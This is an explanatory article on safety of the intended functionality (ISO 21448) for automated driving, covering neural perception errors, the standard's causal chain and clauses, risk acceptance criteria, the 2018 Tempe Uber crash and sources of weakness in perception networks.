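# Scenario-based validation and the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) for automated driving with neural perception

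## How an automated car sees, and why a car without faults can still be dangerous

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that fully drives a car, with no human watching the road. Such a system can hit someone even when nothing in it has broken, because its software may misread the scene or its designers may never have thought of the situation. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from these causes, and the international standard ISO 21448 sets out how to work towards it. Much of that work is scenario-based validation, which means running the system through many traffic situations, in simulation and on real roads, to find the ones it handles dangerously.

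Automated cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). These cars use neural networks to recognize what is around them, and nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network which scenes it will get wrong.

### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide the work of an automated car into sensing, planning and acting, as does ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). For sensing, cameras pick up colour and writing, such as traffic lights and street signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures the shape and distance of whatever reflects them. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo uses all three, along with a detailed stored map, and argues that cameras alone are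 not enough. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the company's newest onboard computer takes in data from 13 cameras at once and turns raw data into driving commands within milliseconds.

A camera frame is a grid of millions of brightness values. The perception network turns that grid, or the corresponding lidar or radar data, into a description that the rest of the software can use. For each object it typically outputs a box (position, size and heading), a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the data support the detection. Software then drops detections that score below a chosen threshold. Further processing links an object's boxes from successive frames into a track, which gives its speed and direction. Some networks also produce a map of the free space the car can drive into, or masks that assign every pixel to a category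 such as road, kerb or person.

The result is the car's world model, and in most designs the planning software relies on it alone. The planner predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path for the next few seconds. Actuation carries out the path through steering, motor and brakes. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in a world model by what is wrong: an object's state (a car is moving faster than the estimate), its class (a pedestrian appears as a cyclist) or its existence. A false negative is a real object that the system missed. A false positive is a ghost object, for which the car may brake in front of following traffic. Lowering the detection threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

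### Training, and why it leaves no readable rules

No engineer writes the rules by which a perception network finds a pedestrian. Engineers collect recordings from the road, and people, often with software to help them, mark the pedestrians, vehicles and lane lines in them. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose outcome depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which usually start out random. For each training image x_i the network computes an output f(x_i; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters together. A loss function ℓ then measures how far that output lies from the marked answer y_i. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over all N images small:

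L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

After each small batch of images, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers that works well on images like those in the training set.

Because L is an average, rare situations barely affect it. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian against low sun. If a network gets every one of those images wrong, its overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, which is easy to overlook in a test report. Engineers can collect more such images or give them extra weight, but only once they know that low sun is a problem.

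*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes four obstacles to showing that a trained component is safe. The training set is always incomplete, and it may under-represent dangerous cases because they are rare. Developers can estimate the error rate, but the estimate carries only a statistical guarantee, and the rate on the road may differ. Retraining, even on the same data, can produce very different parameters that behave similarly, so an earlier safety assessment may not apply to the new version. The network is also opaque, because engineers can inspect every parameter and output but cannot tell from the parameters why the network produced a given output.

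By contrast, a simplified conventional controller for emergency braking receives the gap to the obstacle ahead and the closing speed, divides the gap by the speed to get the time to collision, and brakes hard if the result is below 1.5 seconds. At a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the time is 1.33 seconds, and the car brakes. A reviewer can check these few lines of code against the written requirement. She will notice that a closing speed of zero needs separate handling, because the program would otherwise divide by zero. Because the code has a single threshold, she can also establish from a few tests on either side of 1.5 seconds what it will do at every other gap and speed.

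The controller relies on another component to supply the gap, though, and a comparable requirement for that component is hard to write. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suspect that functions such as recognising pedestrians may be impossible to specify in full, because people themselves understand the category "pedestrian" partly through examples. A partial specification is possible; if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, for example, software can reject taller detections. This rule removes some false detections but does not recover pedestrians the network missed.

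### What functional safety covers

Carmakers had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, years before ISO 21448 appeared. It was first published in 2011 and deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the second edition of the standard, names two sources of malfunction. Random hardware failures include a memory cell that flips or a connection that breaks. Systematic failures, including software bugs, come from mistakes in design or production.

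The procedure starts with a list of hazards. For each one, the team rates how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could still prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. A failure gets a D if it could kill someone in conditions that occur in most driving and a driver could do little to prevent it. Engineers then refine each safety goal into requirements, the requirements into a design and the design into code, and test each stage against the requirement it came from. This process is called the V-model because it is drawn as a V, with the development stages going down one side and the matching tests going up the other.

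A trained network fits this scheme badly. Salay and colleagues point out that the V-model requires a full specification of each component, which a set of example images does not provide. They also reviewed the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition and found that, of the 34 that apply to individual software units, about 40 per cent had no meaning for a trained network, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. Other techniques carry over well, such as deliberately damaging a component to see how the rest of the system responds.

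This approach works against actual faults, and automated cars need it as much as any others. Waymo builds its onboard computer as two units that normally share the work, and either can take over if the other develops a fault. But ISO 26262 does not address what engineers call nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job while everything in it works as designed. ISO made this exclusion explicit in the 2011 edition, even for brakes and adaptive cruise control, and kept it in 2018. The exclusion rests on an assumption, spelled out in the introduction to ISO 21448, that the intended function is safe and danger comes from departures from it. That is reasonable for brakes, since brakes that work as intended will stop the car.

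### A pedestrian against low sun

In an invented example, a car that relies on cameras drives at 50 kilometres per hour along a city street on a clear October afternoon, towards a low sun. A woman in a pale coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The camera works properly and delivers every frame on time, but glare washes out most of her outline. The network gives her a score of about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software drops the detection. The planner's world model shows an empty road, and the car holds its speed. It reaches her in just under three seconds. With half a second to react and firm braking, it could have stopped in about 23 metres.

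The car's fault memory is empty afterwards. The camera met its specification, the processor made no arithmetical error, and the software ran as its programmers wrote it. A spare computer would not have helped if it ran the same network on the same pictures. The network may even have met its requirement, if that was to find 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a test set with few pictures of low sun. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, observes that a system can meet functional safety requirements and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly.

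ISO acknowledges that a network's failure to detect pedestrians could be classed as a systematic fault, the kind of design defect ISO 26262 already covers, but it treats such shortcomings separately because the remedies differ. A programmer can fix a bug by correcting the faulty line of code, but the network has no such line. The maker can instead add training images, fit a lidar or slow the car down in glare, but only after discovering that the network has trouble with low sun.

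### Where the car may drive, and who is watching

A maker can also keep the car out of conditions that it handles badly. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the field, gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A narrow ODD leaves fewer situations to test, but it also limits business. For example, a taxi service that excluded low sun would have to stop on every clear morning and evening. Conditions can also change during a trip. SAE's vocabulary includes the case of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have faded.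 The system may bridge a short gap by other means, such as following the car ahead, but must ask the human to take over if the gap continues.

The same document sorts driving automation into six levels by who does what:

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the human does | Tied to an ODD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Takes no lasting part in the driving | Drives | Does not apply |
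| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving | Stays ready to take over on request | Yes |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving, and makes the car safe by itself if it cannot go on | Rides as a passenger | Yes |
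| 5 | Full driving automation | Does everything a Level 4 system does, wherever a person could drive | Rides as a passenger | No |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance in the ordinary sense, since a driver must watch the road throughout. A system's level depends on what its designers intended, not on how well it drives, so a driver who dozes off at Level 2 still has the role of driver.

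For perception errors, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. With Level 2 driver assistance, an attentive driver sees the woman in the pale coat and brakes. At Level 3, the user need not watch the road, but she must be ready to act when the system prompts her to or when something has evidently broken. Missing a pedestrian does not trigger a prompt. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly, but ISO 21448 covers it along with Levels 1 to 5.

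### Verification and validation

Tests of a car in traffic are usually described in terms of scenarios. ISO (2022) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, shaped by what people and vehicles do and by events such as a light turning green. Each scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather and everyone present. The invented case, from the step off the kerb to the impact, is a scenario.

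Verification checks a system against its written requirements, while validation checks whether it is safe enough in the traffic it will meet. ISO ties validation to acceptance criteria that the developer sets beforehand, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. The car in the invented case could pass every verification test. Only validation could have caught the problem, and only if somebody had tested the car with a pedestrian against low sun, on the road or in simulation.

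Perception systems depend heavily on validation, because nobody can fully verify a component that lacks a full specification. Hoss and colleagues point out that to score a perception system on a real road, testers must know what was actually there, which requires a second, more accurate set of measurements. They note that simulation avoids this problem because the computer places every object, but it is hard to simulate how real sensors respond to light and weather. They reviewed the literature up to 2020 and found no common method for real-world perception tests.

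### When perception and planning merge

Testers can inspect the object list that passes from perception to planning. After the invented accident, an engineer could see from the log that the pedestrian was missing from the list. An end-to-end driving model has no such list to inspect. A single network, or several that developers train together, takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage this approach. They argued that any internal division of functions in such a model emerges in training and can change arbitrarily with the next retraining, and that in some cases the model needs exponentially more training data than a system with separate parts.

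Much of the industry has moved toward end-to-end models. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) dates Tesla's change to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, then a driver-assistance system, and describes similar plans at Rivian and at Mercedes-Benz with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Waymo has taken a middle course, replacing many small modules with a few large models. It holds that decisions in a pure end-to-end system are too hard to understand, so a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Developers can train an end-to-end model to also output an object list, but they still have to establish whether the model's steering depends on that list.

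Evidence that a car is safe can therefore come from what the system does in tests and on the road (behavioural evidence) or from how it arrives at its outputs (mechanism evidence). The reviewer of the braking controller had both, and she could stop after a few tests because she could read the code. A tester who has watched a perception network find a thousand pedestrians against low sun has no comparable code from which to predict whether it will find the next one, in a different coat on a wetter road. She can only run more tests and choose them well. Can testing behaviour widely enough replace knowing how the network decides?

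## How ISO 21448 traces a hazard from a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 consists of a causal model, which describes how a car without faults can injure someone, and a series of activities for finding and addressing the causes.

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. ISO published a first version in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard. ISO wrote that version for emergency braking and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The full standard followed in June 2022. According to its foreword, ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions and added a clause on the period after release. A second edition is at an early stage of preparation. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 14 October 2025 as the start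 of the revision, and ISO opened a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition remains in force.

### The chain from condition to harm

The model links a feature of the traffic situation to an injury. The table shows it applied to the invented case of a pedestrian against low sun and to ISO's example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

| Link | Meaning | Pedestrian against low sun | Braking for a road sign |
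|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the scenario that sets off the wrong reaction | Glare washes out her outline | A sign resembles a vehicle in the sensor data |
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit in what a component can do | The network is poor at finding people in glare | The software confuses some signs with vehicles |
| Output insufficiency | The wrong output of one component | The object list lacks a pedestrian | The object list contains a vehicle that does not exist |
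| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole car then does | It holds its speed | It brakes hard on a clear road |
| Hazardous event | The danger coincides with a situation in which it can hurt someone | She is in the car's path | Another car is following closely |
| Harm | Injury to a person | The car hits her | The following car hits it and someone is hurt |

The standard treats the links separately because each can occur without causing the next. If the camera misses a pedestrian, no harm results if lidar detects her. ISO 21448 therefore distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a multiple-point insufficiency, which does so only in combination with a weakness in another component. Hazardous behaviour does not always cause harm either. A car that brakes for a sign on an empty road has behaved hazardously, but there is no other car to hit it.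 Even if a car is close behind, its driver may react in time. Testers can therefore count hazardous behaviour before anyone is hurt.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448's definitions of these terms are circular. The standard defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, but it never defines hazardous behaviour, and its diagrams explain it only by its causes and consequences. The definition of SOTIF rests on these terms, so it is unclear too. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

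### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car drive too close to the one ahead. Another is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit in technical capability, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. The difference affects the remedy, since rewriting a requirement does not increase a camera's range.

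Perception networks blur the distinction between a performance insufficiency and an insufficiency of specification. If a network misses people in wheelchairs because its training set contains hardly any, it has a performance insufficiency relative to a written requirement to detect pedestrians. But the training images are also the developers' most detailed description of what a pedestrian looks like, so the same miss can also be seen as an insufficiency of specification. The chain leads to the same harm under either classification, but a reviewer who compares only the written requirements with the ODD will not find a gap in the training images.

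### Where misuse fits

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend, and places it in the chain according to its effect. Direct misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour, so the standard treats it as a potential triggering condition. For example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a city, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse does not change what the car does but makes the outcome worse or harder to prevent. A driver who falls asleep at Level 2 cannot correct a steering error, and a passenger without a seat belt will be hurt more badly in a collision.

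Harm may require two weaknesses to coincide. ISO describes a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver. One triggering condition causes the car to steer wrongly, while another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Developers have to look for both conditions. They do not have to deal with deliberate deception, which ISO calls feature abuse. A 2021 ISO draft gives the example of a driver who fools the hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand.

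### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's developmental automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

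The system detected her early enough for the car to stop, 5.6 seconds before impact according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the NTSB's findings. At 43 miles per hour, the speed Just Auto took from the preliminary report, the car was then about 108 metres away. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 26 metres.

Instead, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, between vehicle, bicycle and "other". ISO 21448 calls this an output insufficiency. By itself it need not have been dangerous, because an object moving steadily across the road is a reason to slow down whatever its class. But Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Each time, it treated a woman who had been crossing the road for seconds as a new object, with no past movement from which to predict her path. This was a multiple-point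 insufficiency, because the unstable labels became dangerous through a rule in another part of the software.

The specification also had a gap. The system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to NTSB documents quoted by KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster. Herzberg was crossing 360 feet (about 110 metres) from the nearest crosswalk.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres from her. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. Immediate full braking could not have prevented the collision, but by the same rough calculation it would have cut the speed at impact to about 15 miles per hour. KQED reported that Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

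The operator was the remaining protection. Tempe police determined that she had been watching a television programme, which is indirect misuse in ISO's terms. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The company had made such a failure more dangerous. It had cut operators per car from two to one five months earlier, according to Streetsblog USA, and its Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan.

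The causal model is useful here because it includes all these contributions, whereas a search for one culprit would stop at the operator. It also separates causes by how well engineers can explain them. The discarded history and the one-second delay were rules that an engineer could find by reading the design. The changes in classification are harder to explain, because the log records when each label changed but not what in the sensor data changed it.

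### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 calls a hazardous scenario "known" when the developers have identified it as hazardous for their particular system. Common knowledge that a scenario occurs is not enough. Drivers know that people cross roads between crosswalks, for example, but Uber's design made no provision for it. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 1 contains known scenarios that the system handles safely, and Area 2 contains known hazardous scenarios. Area 3 contains unknown hazardous scenarios, often called "unknown unsafe", and Area 4 contains unknown scenarios that the system would handle safely.

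Developers try to enlarge Area 1 and shrink Areas 2 and 3. They move a scenario from Area 2 to Area 1 by improving the system or by restricting its use, for instance by excluding the scenario from the ODD. They shrink Area 3 by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. When a test driver discovers one, it moves to Area 2, where the developers can work on it. Area 4 requires no action, and the 2019 specification includes it only for completeness.

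Testers cannot directly measure the size of Area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, because identifying a scenario in order to count it makes it known. If a month of testing turns up nothing new, Area 3 may be small, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. In 2019, ISO described the areas as a "mental model" and suggested imagining their sizes as proportions of all scenarios. Even a correct proportion would not give the risk, because a thousand scenarios that almost never occur can pose less risk than one that occurs every sunny evening. Testers can, however, estimate how often the car behaves dangerously from a sample of driving.

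After a network is retrained, a situation that the old version handled safely may become hazardous without anyone noticing. ISO's 2019 specification recommends retesting, on every release, the triggering events that earlier tests showed to be dangerous. This protects against the return of known problems, but it doesn't cover situations that earlier tests found safe.

### The clauses as a loop

The standard applies this picture in nine working clauses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises each clause, and the table combines these summaries with ISO's own lists of inputs and results.

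| Clause | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | The intended function, its uses, sensors and software, and limitations already known | A specification that the team updates after each round |
| 6. Hazards | The specification | Hazardous behaviours, their possible consequences, and criteria for acceptable risk |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The specification, the hazards and experience from earlier projects | Possible causes, and a judgement on whether the system's response to them is acceptable |
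| 8. Modifications | Responses that were not acceptable | A changed system or a narrower use, which leads back to Clause 5 |
| 9. Test strategy | The design, the acceptance criteria and the triggering conditions | Test methods, a target for each, and the reasons for choosing them |
| 10. Known scenarios | The strategy and the hazardous scenarios found so far | Test results and an evaluation of the risk from these scenarios |
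| 11. Unknown scenarios | The strategy and the earlier test results | Results of exploratory testing and an evaluation of the risk that remains |
| 12. Release | The results of all the preceding work | An argument that the system is safe enough, and a recommendation on release |
| 13. Operation | Observations from cars in use | Newly discovered problems, which start another round |

According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes an extension of ISO's causal model, developers return to Clause 8 and modify the system whenever the risk fails to meet the criteria after the analysis, the tests of known scenarios or the search for unknown ones.

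The 2019 specification includes a worked example of an emergency braking system that uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. In Clause 6 the team considers only consequences, in this case that braking without cause could lead to a rear-end collision. It rates the severity and controllability of that event, but unlike in ISO 26262, the ratings do not produce an integrity level. The team asks only whether the behaviour is harmless or generally controllable. If it is neither, the team keeps analysing it.

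In Clause 7, the team looks for causes. It can start from a component's known limits and look for situations that would expose them, or start from the surroundings and ask how they might affect each component. In the example, manhole covers, tunnels and drink cans can return radar echoes that look like an obstacle. ISO's other candidates include a rising sun ahead of a camera and a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. Under Clause 8, the developers limit how hard or how long the system may brake, which does not prevent false detections but makes their consequences milder.

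The team then repeats the known cases on a test track, in simulation or on a long test drive. In ISO's example, the team eliminates every case except a moving drink can, which it accepts on the assumption that one is very unlikely to appear in front of the car. For Clause 11, the team drives a long distance under conditions representative of the market to gather statistical evidence about scenarios it has not thought of.

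The release decision in the 2019 specification has three possible outcomes. The team recommends acceptance if the tests covered the intended uses and the known triggering events, the car can reach a safe state when necessary, and sufficient testing revealed no behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If such behaviour did appear, the team can still recommend conditional acceptance if it can argue that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise it recommends rejection. Clause 13, new in 2022, also requires developers to monitor the cars in use after release.

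### How much risk is acceptable

"Safe enough" in Clause 12 refers back to the acceptance criteria from Clause 6, which can be numerical or not. ISO names four principles on which developers may base them:

- GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system carry no significantly higher risk than comparable existing ones.
- Positive risk balance requires that the system prevent more harm than it causes.
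- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost too much for what it achieves.
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk of death with the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

These principles can give different answers. A driverless car that kills slightly fewer people than human drivers do has a positive risk balance, but it fails ALARP if one more inexpensive sensor would have prevented many of the remaining deaths. GAMAB, as ISO explained it in 2019, allows the risk from one hazard to rise if the risk from others falls by enough. Under GAMAB alone, a maker could offset additional injuries to cyclists with fewer injuries to car occupants. Clause 7 of the 2022 standard limits such trade-offs by requiring that no known scenario lead to unreasonable risk for specific road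 users.

In ISO 21448's numerical example for needless emergency braking, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To set this limit, developers divide the total distance driven in a country by the number of such collisions. Betschinske and colleagues note that the limit is strict in that most needless braking causes no collision, but lenient in that emergency braking does not prevent every collision that humans cause.

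A second calculation in the standard's annex converts a criterion for harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour:

A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

Here A_H is the acceptable rate of harm and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous situation, that nobody brings the situation under control, and that injury follows. Suppose the criterion allows one injury per 10 million kilometres. Another car is close behind in one of ten needless brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in one of ten such cases, and half of these collisions injure someone. One needless braking in 200 then causes an injury, so the system may brake needlessly at most once every 50,000 kilometres. Testers can check this braking rate far sooner than they could check the injury rate.

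The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. Putze and colleagues object that ISO takes them as known from field data, although they vary with the system. A car whose route planner prefers motorways, for example, will spend more time behind lorries. They also object that the formula considers only one kind of hazardous behaviour, while the same harm can come about in several ways. In their example, plates of ice fall from the roof of a lorry and hit an automated car. The car may have been following too closely because its sensors could not make out the load, or its specification may have prescribed an inadequate evasive manoeuvre. They propose adding up all the combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that lead to a harm H:

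P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

The sum gives an upper limit on the probability of harm if harm arises only through combinations the developers have identified. It excludes the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3, so developers still need evidence about those, however precisely they calculate the risk from known hazards.

Once developers have a criterion for the whole system, they can also divide it among classes of scenario. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes this step as setting measurable targets for each class, to be checked in simulation, on a test track or on the road.

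### What the standard leaves to judgement

For unknown scenarios, ISO requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria. It suggests methods such as long test drives, fleet tests and randomised inputs, but sets no minimum distance or number of scenarios, so developers choose how much to test and justify that choice. In 2019, ISO said the aim was to make Area 3 as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", which doesn't specify how much effort is enough. The moving drink can scenario passed based on an assumption about how often cans roll in front of cars.

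Putze and colleagues found few binding requirements in the 2022 text. The word "shall", which marks a requirement, appears only in the short statements of objectives at the start of each clause. The clauses on hazards, causes and test strategy do not require developers to quantify risk. Civil aviation, by contrast, requires that a potentially catastrophic failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Putze and colleagues also note that ISO gives no general justification for its yes-or-no treatment of severity and controllability, which they consider a step backwards from the graded scheme in ISO 26262.

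The looseness has some merit, because the standard covers both a braking aid that acts for a second and a taxi that drives all day without a human, and one numerical limit would hardly suit both. A compulsory number could also hide guesswork, as with the three probabilities in the braking formula. But German regulations accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, so much depends on how critically an assessor reads the developer's reasons. Any limit would still rest on a moral judgement, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context by society's valid moral concepts, and test results cannot settle what those concepts are.

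One of the 2019 specification's methods for deriving tests, "analysis of algorithms and their decision paths", is also hard to apply to perception networks. In the specification's image recognition example, developers study the algorithm's decision paths to learn which real conditions it is sensitive to, then give those conditions extra weight in simulation. Engineers cannot follow the decision paths of an opaque network, so they have to find its triggering conditions from experience, from knowledge of the sensors, or by testing inputs and observing the outputs.

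## Finding the triggering conditions of a neural perception network

A perception network's weak spots arise in training, and its developers have to discover them afterwards. They can't start from physics, as they can when looking for a sensor's triggering conditions. An engineer who knows that low sun saturates a camera's pixels and that fog scatters lidar pulses can predict many sensor failures before the first test drive.

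### Why a network is harder to analyse than a sensor

Developers have no complete specification of "pedestrian" to check a network against, and they cannot fully specify the environment the network operates in either. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study from the car-parts supplier Bosch, compares two descriptions of the same intersection. A description for a planner has to cover lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. A description for a camera network would also have to cover the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. Specifying all of this at the level of pixels is infeasible, since even a greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 10^240 possible versions. The written ODD therefore stays coarse, and developers record data in varied real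 conditions partly to capture details that nobody thought to write down.

The categories in an ODD may also be the wrong ones for predicting errors. A network forms its own features during training, and most of them mean little to a person. "Rain" may matter less than some texture that is common in rainy pictures. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a photograph of a monkey. Few engineers would think to list such a combination as a triggering condition.

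Small changes in lighting or sensor noise can also change the network's output, a weakness known as brittleness. In a short video in which almost nothing changes, the network may detect an object, such as a pedestrian, in one frame and miss it in the next. Testers can therefore infer less from a passed test than they could with the simple braking controller, for which a few tests were enough.

The network's confidence score is a poor guide to where it will fail. Many networks compute the score with a function called softmax, which turns a raw score z_i for each class into a number between 0 and 1:

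p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on. If the raw scores for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 6, 2 and 1, the pedestrian class gets 0.98, even if the object is a kangaroo. The number reflects only how far "pedestrian" outscored the other classes. Developers can adjust the probabilities to match the error rates on test data, but the match gets worse on data unlike the training set.

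In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) showed that a network's reported uncertainty can be a misleading sign of unfamiliar input. They trained a network that reports its uncertainty for each pixel on city street images without bad weather, then averaged the uncertainty over each new image. When they compared a familiar image with one from Indian roads, the Indian image had the higher average only 9.5 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. A second network scored 70 per cent on the Indian images but only 18.5 per cent on another unfamiliar set. Part of the problem was the averaging, which hides patterns within the image. When they instead compared the first network's internal activations with those from its training images, they could tell the Indian images from familiar ones more than 99 per cent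 of the time.

Retraining can also change a network's weak spots. According to Abrecht and colleagues, two networks with the same overall score can have completely different weak spots, because the training data and loss function do not fully determine what a network learns. A list of triggering conditions therefore applies to only one version of the network.

### Fourteen places to look

Even if triggering conditions are hard to foresee, developers can look for the sources of a network's weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues call these sources "safety concerns" and list fourteen of them, up from nine in a 2020 version. They place each concern just before the functional insufficiency in ISO 21448's causal chain. In one of their examples, the training set contains no signs like a certain stop sign (the concern), so the network cannot recognise it (the insufficiency). When the sign appears on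 the road (the triggering condition), the network gives a wrong output and the car may drive on, although it still stops if the network mistakes the sign for another one that requires stopping.

| Source | Safety concern | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | The ODD is hard to specify | Developers overlook properties that affect the network |
| Open world | The data do not cover the ODD | The network learns rare objects poorly |
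| Open world | The world changes | New triggering conditions appear after release, such as electric scooters |
| Data | Training data leak into the test set | Nearly identical images in both sets hide an insufficiency |
| Data | Labels are wrong | The network learns errors, and tests may count them as correct |
| Data | Data are biased | Detection is weaker for groups with few examples, such as wheelchair users |
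| Data | Development data differ from the car's data | A different camera or artificial images teach the wrong features |
| Network | Training choices have side effects | A standard loss counts "person taken for road" as no worse than "bus taken for truck" |
| Network | Uncertainty is hard to measure | Other components trust a wrong output |
| Network | Brittleness | A slight change in the input becomes a triggering condition |
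| Network | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot trace a wrong output to its cause |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and result differ | The network has properties nobody asked for |
| Evaluation | Metrics ignore safety | Many easy, distant objects can outweigh a missed pedestrian nearby |
| Evaluation | Rare cases are missing from tests | An insufficiency remains unknown |

Abrecht and colleagues define every concern as a source of insufficiency, but several concerns fit that definition loosely. Leaked test data and unsuitable metrics let developers overestimate how well a network finds pedestrians, but do not make it worse at finding them. The distinction affects the remedy, because a new test set exposes a weakness, but only a change to the network or the car reduces it.

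The list is most useful when one error has several possible causes. A network may miss a stop sign because it has never seen that design, or because someone has stuck a patch on the sign with a pattern designed to confuse the network. Training on more pictures of signs would help with the unfamiliar design, while the remedy for the patch is training on manipulated images or adding a second sensor.

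*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) ranks five limitations by how dangerous they are: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air) and lack of robustness to small changes. It assesses each limitation both as a cause of accidents, using the hazard analysis from ISO 26262, and as an opening for attackers, using the corresponding method from the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

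Poor generalisation and lack of robustness are the most serious in this assessment. Both can cause accidental collisions, and an attacker can exploit both, for instance with a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road. Implausible outputs pose a relatively low safety risk but a greater security risk. Lack of explainability is not rated as directly hazardous, but it hides other failures from the people responsible for finding them.

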